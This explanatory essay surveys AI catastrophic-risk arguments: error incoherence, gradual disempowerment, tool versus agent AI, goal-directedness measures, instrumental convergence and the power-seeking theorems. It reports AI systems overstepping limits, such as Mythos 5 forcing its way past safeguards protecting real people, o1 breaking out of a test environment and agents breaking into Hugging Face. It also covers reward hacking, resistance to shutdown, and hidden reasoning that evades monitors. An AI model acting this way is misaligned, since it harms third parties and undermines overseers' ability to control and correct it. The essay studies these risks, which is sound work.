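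The company also thinks it made a mistake in training. It had produced a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in accepting failure and respecting limits, but chose a version without them, which employees found more usable. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 scenario, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour on a real network could be better than the figure suggests.

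Most of the public evidence about the incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how they look. It signed an agreement for the evaluator METR to investigate them independently, with access to staff and transcripts, for an initial eight weeks that both organisations can agree to extend. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a separate document, the company's August risk report, and relied on that report alone. Anthropic could veto publication of the review but removed nothing.

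### Consistent and inconsistent errors

How worrying such failures are depends partly on whether they follow a pattern. An error that recurs in the same form could, over many actions, push the world steadily in one direction. Errors that vary from one attempt to the next are more likely to cancel out or stay local. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind today's models produce. They began with a standard formula from statistics:

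Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average when it repeats the same task. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its wrong answers average out to the right one.

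Suppose that the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and three models each answer many times (the numbers are invented).

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The models in the first two rows are equally inaccurate, but they need different remedies. Averaging many answers from the second model would give a result close to 10, but it wouldn't help the first model, because its answers are all wrong by the same amount.

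Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed and measured how far it was from passing them all. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula for probabilities.

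Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, in every setting, partly because models think longer about harder tasks. To control for difficulty, the researchers split all the attempts at a given question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was markedly more incoherent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue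 it steadily over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues predict from this that capable AIs will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the people who run AI systems have much to learn from those who run chemical plants and airlines. They should limit what one faulty action can affect, make actions reversible where possible, and have something independent check the important ones. Averaging several answers also helps, though not after an action has already done damage, such as deleting a database. When the researchers combined answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number combined.

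The prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Incoherence is measured as a share of total error, so it can rise while inconsistent errors become rarer. If total error falls from 20 to 5 and the incoherent share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the inconsistent part falls from 10 to 4 and the consistent part falls from 10 to 1. That result would support the claim about proportions but not a forecast of more accidents. The models tested are also well behind current ones, and the tasks were much shorter than the Anthropic runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours.

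A more serious limit is that every task used to measure bias had a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on these tasks. When training does, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model gets better at what it was rewarded for. They therefore think their results make it relatively more important to study faulty training objectives and reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

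A stable false belief also produces the consistent error that Hägele and colleagues associate with pursuit of a wrong goal. In the Anthropic incidents, all four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same real company for the fictional one. When researchers replayed the research model's deliberation about whether the internet was real, it wrongly concluded 75 per cent of the time that it was in a simulation. These failures resemble industrial accidents in that no model was pursuing anything beyond its task, yet they had the regularity that the formula assigns to bias. Consistent errors therefore do not show that an AI has a goal of its own.

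### Many systems and no culprit

The combined effect of many AI systems can be harmful even if none of them makes an error. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental AI development could end in an existential catastrophe as people lose influence over the systems that run society. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without hostile AI or any single transformative advance. Earlier research had examined how AI affects individual parts of society, and the paper extends that reasoning to all of them together.

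The process starts with work. Once an AI can do a job as well as a person for less money, an employer who keeps the person has higher costs than a competitor who uses the AI. The employer either switches to the AI too or loses customers to that competitor. Both are trying to stay in business, and neither wants to disempower anyone.

Workers then lose influence as well as wages. They can affect how firms behave by threatening to strike or resign, even where the law gives them no say, but this stops working when a firm can run without them. As their incomes fall, they also matter less as customers, so companies have less reason to make what workers want.

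Governments depend on people too. They tax wages, and they need citizens to serve as officials, police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies and runs its offices with software needs much less cooperation from the public. Some oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because a government that can pay its bills without taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

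These changes reinforce one another. Firms that have grown rich from automation can spend more on lobbying against the taxes that would share out the gains. People who have lost income and bargaining power are less able to resist. If AI systems also write much of what people read and advise the officials who make policy, public opinion about the changes comes to depend on the systems causing them. Elections may continue throughout, and people may still be alive and even comfortable at the end, but they can no longer change the course their society is taking.

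Capability is essential to every step of this argument. The motives involved are ordinary ones, such as profit and convenience, and they belong to people. That makes it hard to know where to intervene, because a developer could test every model thoroughly and find nothing to fix. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents. In its pathway, widespread use of AI leads to the loss of viable jobs, which leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention has to happen in society, by managing how AI is integrated and making sure that people's needs are met.

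*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume, sometimes implicitly, that technology keeps advancing uninterrupted while people lose power. But mass unemployment could cut the spending that pays for AI development, or provoke unrest that halts it. In either case the process would stop, perhaps painfully, before it was complete.

People can also lose their jobs without losing their influence. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them. If voters saw mass unemployment coming, they could vote to tax AI companies and distribute the proceeds while they still had the power to do so. A slow process would give them time to act, unlike a sudden attack.

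Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could avoid the outcome, but expect this to take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social reforms. They doubt that this will happen unprompted, because a country that slows automation on its own is immediately worse off while its rivals gain. This competitive pressure makes the early steps of the argument quite plausible. The last step, a permanent loss of human influence, is much less certain, because it requires AI to replace people in nearly every role that gives them leverage and every attempt at correction to fail.

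### Whether undirected errors add up

There is a good reason to doubt that accidents could ever amount to a catastrophe: an error doesn't search for a way past safeguards or return to one that works, as an attacker does. If three independent safeguards each stop 99 errors in 100, only one random error in a million gets past all three, but an attacker can look for that case and use it repeatedly. And when engineers repair the cause of an accident, nothing adapts to get around the repair. Shah and colleagues ranked mistakes below misuse and misalignment for much the same reason.

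Scale weakens the argument somewhat. If AI systems take a trillion actions a year and one in a thousand is a serious error, a thousand of the resulting billion errors pass all three safeguards. A thousand separate accidents a year would be a grave public problem, as road deaths are. But scale alone increases the number of accidents, not their size, so it does not turn them into a catastrophe.

Shared faults are more dangerous, because errors and safeguards can no longer be assumed to be independent. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model gets the same blind spots in every copy, whereas a thousand employees would each have different ones. Using several suppliers may not help much. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. A single misleading circumstance could then trigger the same mistake in many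 places at once.

Safeguards can share the fault too. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model's mistaken account misled the monitor even though the model had not been trying to fool it. If an error that passes the first of the three safeguards always passes the other two, one error in 100 gets through instead of one in a million. In the example above, that would mean ten million accidents a year instead of a thousand.

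Anthropic found that a separate set of monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour. This supports building some safeguards that do not rely on the model's own explanation.

The danger is greatest where AI acts in seconds and the people who could reverse the damage need days to notice it. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something actively corrects it, and that many real-world actions are irreversible. The software that Mythos 5 published was available for less than an hour, but 15 systems ran it in that time. The first of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Automation can also speed up defence, as it did when the software repository's own security system removed the program.

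The objection also depends on the assumption that errors involve no search, which is true of slips but not of errors made by a capable agent with a false belief. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, many of them attempts to get round obstacles between it and the flag. It was searching very hard for a way to finish its task, and it treated barriers that protected real people as part of the puzzle. It was not trying to harm the companies that ran its software, and it had not identified them. Safeguards built to catch random slips would be a poor defence against such persistent, goal-directed search.

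For error alone to cause a catastrophe, many systems would probably need to share a fault, control something important such as a power grid or a payment network, and act faster than people could shut them down. Nothing in the Anthropic incidents came close to that. All three conditions depend on how people deploy AI as well as on what it can do.

The objection has less force against gradual disempowerment, because competition can undermine a safeguard even if no one wants it to fail. If a government passes a law to slow the replacement of workers, every firm has a reason to look for a way around it, and the firms that find one grow at the expense of the rest. Random errors become noticeable when something breaks, but a company that replaces its staff and makes a larger profit will look successful in its accounts.

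## Whether dangerous capability can exist without goals

The accidents and economic pressures described so far involve AI systems that are very capable but have no aims of their own. If developers can keep building such systems as capability grows, they can concentrate on misuse and accidents. But if AI systems tend to develop aims as they become more capable, those aims will also create a risk. Researchers have argued over which is more likely since at least 2012.

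### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group now called MIRI, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. His main example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. It isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

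Karnofsky thought a tool and an agent differ in only one instruction. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. In nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought this would work even for an AI with general intelligence.

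Critics told him that an AI powerful enough to matter would have to rewrite its own code, and would become an agent in the process. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. Another objection was that a tool must act to gather data, and he answered that it could treat its data as fixed and tell people what else to collect. He conceded more to critics who expected people to build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals, and said the remedy would then be security measures against people who launch unsafe agents. His argument therefore shows that tool AI may be possible, but not that people would settle for it.

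It also relies on the person understanding what the tool recommends. A commenter on the reproduced text imagined a tool that calculates how to bring about "peace on earth" and prompts its user to press Enter. In this scenario, only crickets are left two years later.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied similar reasoning to a whole economy of AI systems. He argued that general intelligence need not belong to a single mind-like agent. A large collection of services, each with a limited task, could together do everything such an agent could, including developing new services. Some of the services might be agents, but they would be products built for particular jobs.

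One of his examples was translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use its knowledge only on the text, because planning for the distant future would waste computation.

Drexler applied the same idea to advice, which seems harder to keep within limits. If developers reward an AI adviser for how well its clients' affairs turn out, training will favour an adviser that manipulates clients into accepting its recommendations. Developers can instead reward it for correctly predicting what would happen if the client chose each option, so that it gets no reward for persuading the client. Drexler acknowledged that competition might still favour advisers whose messages are too appealing, and that AI services could help people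 build dangerous agents.

Companies now compete to sell general agents, contrary to Drexler's claim that these would offer "no compelling value". He also saw little reason to combine jobs such as translating, writing software and helping to develop other models, but one language model can now do all three. His point about limited tasks has held up better. An agent that works on a program for a day and then stops can be very capable without any plans for the following year.

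### Why people turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI is unstable for two reasons. He was answering Karnofsky, but both reasons also apply to Drexler's services.

One reason to remove people from a process is economic, because the better the software gets, the more a firm loses by keeping them. Suppose a trading decision takes ten seconds, five for the software and five for a person who checks it. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, the decision still takes just over five seconds with the person, but only a twentieth of a second without.

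The person may also stop being useful as a check. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves the software suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

Branwen's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that chooses its own experiments can look for the data it most needs, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human Go games, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

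The economic argument has proved largely correct. The argument about learning is weaker, because Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to spend on a problem. A system can make these choices well without trying to change anything in the outside world, and so remain a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Language models also gained much of their general knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, which involves no action in the world.

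However, that kind of training made the boundary between tools and agents easier to cross. Branwen had considered agent-like planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. A person can ask such a model what a determined agent would do next and connect its answers to software that carries them out. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the tool might recommend this itself. When its owner asks for the best way to achieve something, the right answer may be to put the AI in charge, because it may be the most effective resource available. The tool can give that answer without wanting more power.

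Demand for AI agents does not show that they will have dangerous aims. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives reasons to doubt that the kind of goal-directedness businesses pay for implies "a zealous drive to control the universe". Some goals are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. For example, a company wants an AI agent that books travel to try other flights when one is full and to stop once it has booked the trip.

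### Whether success amounts to wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training an AI to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make it want things, whether or not anybody intends this. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on their website, explains that they mean the AI will behave as though it wants something, by steering the world towards certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change. They are not claiming that it will have human feelings. Another page on the site, *The Road to Wanting*, attributes a very simple form of this behaviour even to a thermostat.

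Soares had made the argument in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A long project in a complicated world runs into unforeseen obstacles, and it is rarely possible to plan for all of them in advance. If each of 20 steps could turn out in three ways, a complete plan would need almost 3.5 billion branches. A successful system must therefore respond to problems as they arise and keep returning to the same target, since one that changed targets after every setback would rarely finish anything. In Soares's example, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

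Two further steps make this an argument about danger. First, an AI may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it on, just as humans invented birth control even though natural selection favoured those who left more descendants. Second, a system that is good at overcoming obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects the idea that computers have desires. He describes a computer as a machine that follows instructions, which may be too complex to understand. He argues that this complexity is not evidence of desires, and that behaviour that looks goal-oriented is "a property of its training". He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

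This shows that describing a system as wanting things can mislead, but it does not refute a claim about how the system behaves. A chess program follows instructions and still beats its opponent whatever the opponent does. Commenters on the post also asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If brains don't, following low-level rules is compatible with having goals.

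A more serious difficulty is that the argument moves from persistence in a task to a lasting aim. A language model asked to raise a company's sales will look for ways around obstacles, and if its user then asks it to cut costs instead, it will do the same for the new task. It "wants" each result in Soares's sense while it works on the task, but its user can change what it "wants" with a new instruction. An AI that resisted that instruction would be much more dangerous, but success at long tasks does not by itself show that a system would resist.

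MIRI's *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and it changes tactics whenever something blocks its plan. But such a goal can be narrow. Stockfish does nothing to prevent anyone from closing the program, because it considers only positions on the board. An AI that manages a factory has to take account of power supplies and people, so its goal has fewer natural limits. The danger depends on how much of the world the system takes into account, as well as on how persistent it is.

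In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a real incident in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. According to *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, OpenAI had trained it to solve general puzzles, not to hack. Mythos 5's search for its flag is a later and more extreme example. Both examples support the claim that training for success produces persistence. But there is no good evidence in either case that the model was pursuing anything beyond its task.

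A reviewer of Soares's 2023 essay suggests some ways to avoid the danger. An AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people often do, and integrity could prevail when the two conflict. Or developers could keep humans involved and avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer does not think either would be easy, but both are possible even if ability and persistence are strongly linked.

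### Being able to plan and acting on a plan

Some of Joe Carlsmith's conditions for an AI to seek power concern agency, while others concern what the AI wants and what it stands to gain. To meet the agency conditions, the AI must be able to make plans, its planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand, and it must be consistent enough to carry a plan through.

A test showing that a model can plan does not show that a plan explains its behaviour. A novelist can work out in detail how to rob a bank without the plan affecting what the novelist does. Similarly, a language model can write an excellent plan for a character in a story, or answer a question out of something like habit, without weighing the consequences of its answer. But the model still has the ability to plan, and a new prompt or further training could put that ability to use.

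Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how fully models use the abilities they have. A poor result on a task does not settle this, because the model may have tried hard and lacked the skill. They therefore compared each model's result with the result it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

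A result of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

In one task, the model had to choose the two blocks that would make the tallest tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error, typically about 10 per cent of the block's height. A sensible approach is to measure each block several times and average the results. To test how well a model could do this, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added a recorded error to each block's true height, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and calculated the tower's true height.

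Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall. The tallest two-block tower is 18 centimetres, and choosing two blocks at random gives 16 on average. In one simulation, the recorded errors might make the 6-centimetre block seem 7.0 centimetres tall and the 8-centimetre block 6.8. The simulated model then picks the 6- and 10-centimetre blocks and gets a tower of 16. The table compares two invented models after many such simulations.

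| | Careful measurer | Poor measurer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tower (cm) | 16 | 16 |
| Tower with full use of abilities (cm) | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Actual tower (cm) | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| Share of the possible gain over random | 60% | 40% |
| Goal-directedness | 0.75 | 1 |

The careful measurer builds the better tower, but the poor measurer is more goal-directed because it does the best it can, while the careful one measures less thoroughly than it could.

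Other tasks were harder. In one, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined building with measuring. As a check on the main measure, Everitt and colleagues counted how often a model tried again after its tower collapsed.

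The study tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even though the tasks involved at most five blocks. The models often took too few measurements, even when they had estimated heights well in a separate task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Encouraging the models to try harder in the prompt helped only somewhat. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and did not simply reflect how well it performed.

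These results are evidence that a model can be more capable than it is goal-directed. They provide little evidence about the size of the gap today, because the models are old and the study left out those that reason at length before acting. Those models were hard to test because they often invented the environment's responses. By 2026, some agents, such as Mythos 5, instead persisted when they should have stopped.

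The method also overstates a model's goal-directedness if the model makes little effort on the separate task used to measure its ability, because the researchers then underestimate how well it could do on the main task. Since the researchers always supply the goal, a high score shows only that the model pursues goals it is given. A system could score 1 on every task and still have no goal between tasks. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness, since people want an agent that will make money but will not commit fraud to do it.

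### A system that explains without acting

If companies want agents and training makes them persistent, AI without goals may have to be designed deliberately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, called "Scientist AI". Developers usually train agents by rewarding them for achieving outcomes. Scientist AI would instead be trained to explain its observations and estimate how likely each explanation is.

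The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that might account for the data. An inference machine would use them to answer questions, weighting each theory by how probable it is:

Probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will lower blood pressure. One theory of the disease has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90 per cent chance that the drug works. A rival theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20 per cent chance. The system should estimate the chance as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent. A system that relied only on the leading theory would give an overconfident estimate of 90 per cent. The system could also suggest experiments by working out which result would best distinguish the two theories, without carrying them out.

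None of this obviously requires the system to prefer one future to another. But a forecast can change what it predicts. If people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might then learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system answer as though it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. They would also keep its training objective independent of its interactions with the real world, so that changing the world could not improve its score.

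They expect such a system to become safer as it gains computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings it closer to that solution. This is attractive because, in experiments they cite, more computation made current systems more prone to deception. But the system is still only a research plan. A strong predictor also has to model agents well to forecast what they will do, and no one has yet shown that developers can train one that never behaves like the agents it models.

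Even if dangerous capability can exist without goals, someone could turn a system that has it back into an agent. They could write an outer program that lists a thousand possible actions and asks the system how likely each one is to give the program's owner control of a rival company. The program would carry out the most promising action, feed the result back to the system, and repeat. The system would have no aims that could skew its estimates. The motive would come from the owner, and the program would add the execution step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out.

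Bengio and colleagues propose a second copy of the system that would withhold answers likely to influence the world in unethical ways. This could stop a customer who reaches the system through a company's website, but not a thief or a government that has its own copy and can remove the check. Removing agency from the system would therefore reduce the risk from its own values much more than the risk from a person's motive. It could even increase the risk of misuse if it led people to treat a very capable system as harmless.

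The design could also protect people from agents that others have built. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes millions of actions, since small chances of harm add up.

### How capability may affect motive

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives reasons to think that the chance of a harmful motive rises with capability, although people often treat the two as separate factors that multiply. It focuses on "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and works against them.

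If a model has to write down its reasoning to work out a complicated deception, its developers have a chance to notice and train the behaviour away, but a model that can do the same reasoning internally leaves no such record. As models get better at this hidden reasoning, a hostile aim is more likely to form and survive training. According to the post, future gains in capability will also probably come increasingly from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks. Some future models may pass information from step to step as internal numbers instead of readable words.

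Capability increases the other factors too. People give more capable systems more access and check less of their work, which increases opportunity. Such systems are also better at escaping control or sabotaging safety research if they try. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of having a hostile aim, a 10 per cent chance of a real opportunity if it has such an aim, and a 5 per cent chance of success if it acts. The overall chance is 0.01 per cent. If its successor doubles all three, the overall chance rises eightfold to 0.08 per cent.

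The post's author guesses that, if a company made no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment, AIs that make AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5 per cent for AIs that make research ten times as fast, and to 25 per cent for AIs just able to do all of it without human help. The author calls these guesses very uncertain. They combine all the ways in which capability affects risk, so the hundredfold increase from 0.25 to 25 per cent does not mean that a hostile motive becomes a hundred times as likely.

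Anthropic's simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 incident showed that newer models do not always behave worse. But that result is about recklessness in pursuing a task, and a model with a hidden aim might behave well in the same test. More capability doesn't necessarily bring worse motives, but developers can't assume that a finding about one model's motives will hold for a more capable successor.

The same connection makes capability tests useful evidence about motive. If a model is too weak at hidden reasoning to plan a deception without writing it down, and its written reasoning contains no sign of one, its developer has some grounds to trust it, perhaps even to monitor stronger models. Redwood Research calls tests of this kind "trustedness evaluations". The author expects models to start failing them well before most of the danger arrives, unless developers keep the models' reasoning readable.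 A model that failed might still have no hostile aim, but its developer could no longer rule one out on the grounds that the model was too weak to hide it.

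## How a harmless goal can lead to harmful means

An AI with a goal as harmless as making paperclips may still act against people. If it plans well, it may work out that more resources or less interference would help it succeed, and the means it chooses to get them could cause harm. This argument still requires the AI to have a goal of some kind.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early case for this in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", by which he meant tendencies rather than instincts. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), he expected sufficiently capable goal-directed systems to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these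 would improve their chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". A final goal is something the agent values for its own sake. Bostrom listed five convergent instrumental goals: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that only wants to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

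Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*. If so, nobody can assume that a very intelligent machine will share human values. If the convergence thesis is also true, people could predict some of the machine's behaviour, and might have reason to fear it, without knowing its final goal.

### Coffee and the off switch

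The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2018 that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same objection in 2019. They argued that people compete for rank because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that a machine without this history could be brilliant and have no interest in ruling anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that even without a wish to dominate, a machine told to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off.

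Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee (the numbers here are invented). It succeeds on 98 per cent of trips if nobody interferes, but someone switches it off on one trip in ten, which lowers its success rate to 88 per cent. If the robot can disable its off switch without spoiling any coffee, it will succeed more often by doing so. But if the delay from disabling the switch spoils 15 per cent of the cups, its success rate falls to 83 per cent, and it does better by leaving the switch alone.

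The robot does not need to hate the person at the switch to resist them. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a system does better by its objective if it stays on whenever the expected value of continuing is higher than that of stopping. People enter the calculation only because they affect whether the task gets done. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need a grudge against the company. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the argument fails if the task is already complete, if another machine can take over, or if obeying an authorised shutdown serves the objective better. Even a system that would do better by staying on cannot resist unless it can affect the switch.

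Resistance of this kind would be worse than an ordinary malfunction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to outwit the people containing it.

Russell's answer is compatible with the claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, because a machine without that wish could still have a reason to disable its off switch. People still disagree about whether anyone would build a machine with such a narrow goal. Bales and colleagues link Pinker to the reply that people control the design of AI systems and can build safe ones, and that doing so is good for business. They accept this in principle but doubt that designers can foresee every way a goal might go wrong. In one case, designers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly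 collecting points instead of winning the race.

### Nine goals in ten

The coffee example depends on one particular goal, but a counting argument tries to cover all goals. Suppose a machine can bring about any of nine outcomes if it stays on, but only one, being off, if someone switches it off. Nobody knows what the machine values, so treat the value of each outcome as an independent random draw from the same range. Each of the ten outcomes then has a one-in-ten chance of being the machine's favourite. For nine goals in ten, the machine can therefore reach its favourite outcome only by staying on, which gives it a reason to do so even if it places no value on survival itself.

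This result assumes that staying on carries no penalty. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the nine outcomes is worth 0.9 on average, and being off is worth 0.5. If staying on requires a struggle that reduces the value of the outcome by 0.4, staying on is better under only half of the possible goals.

It also assumes that the machine can choose among the nine outcomes. If the outcome were left to chance, staying on would be worth the average of the nine instead of the best, and random goals would favour staying on only half the time. A machine that can steer what happens next therefore has more reason to stay on, so capability can strengthen an instrumental motive.

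### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains the model. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. Its next state depends only on its current state and what it does there. Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over the rewards it might have:

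Power of a state = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (best total reward achievable from the state − reward for being there now)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The subtraction removes the reward the agent already has, because power concerns the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. In the ten-outcome example, if the machine stays permanently in whichever outcome it reaches, its power is 0.9 while it can still choose and 0.5 once it is off.

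According to one theorem, a state gives at least as much power as another under most rewards if the futures available from it include a copy of all those available from the other, perhaps with the outcomes relabelled. A second theorem shows that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice, provided no other action leads to either set. Designers often represent being off as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most rewards favour avoiding it.

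"Most" has a technical meaning here. Given any beliefs about which states give which rewards, if we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one. The theorems also assume that the agent always makes the best possible choices for its reward, which a trained system may not do. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that training a system with a reward does not show that it tries to maximise that reward when people use it.

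Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. That tendency would matter much more for human safety than a tendency to avoid shutdown.

An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to describing harm to people. In it, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe to maximize total value. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will take that region's resources whenever doing so produces a gain elsewhere. If it cares about the region only up to a limit, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. An AI that cared a little about people could therefore take what they need to live. Thorstad replies that designers choose how much weight the human region gets. With a large enough weight, the same agent would move resources towards people.

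### Counting sheep

Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely between the states inside. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorem now implies that most rewards favour going in. If 81 dream states replaced "off" in the ten-outcome example, only nine goals in 90 would favour staying out.

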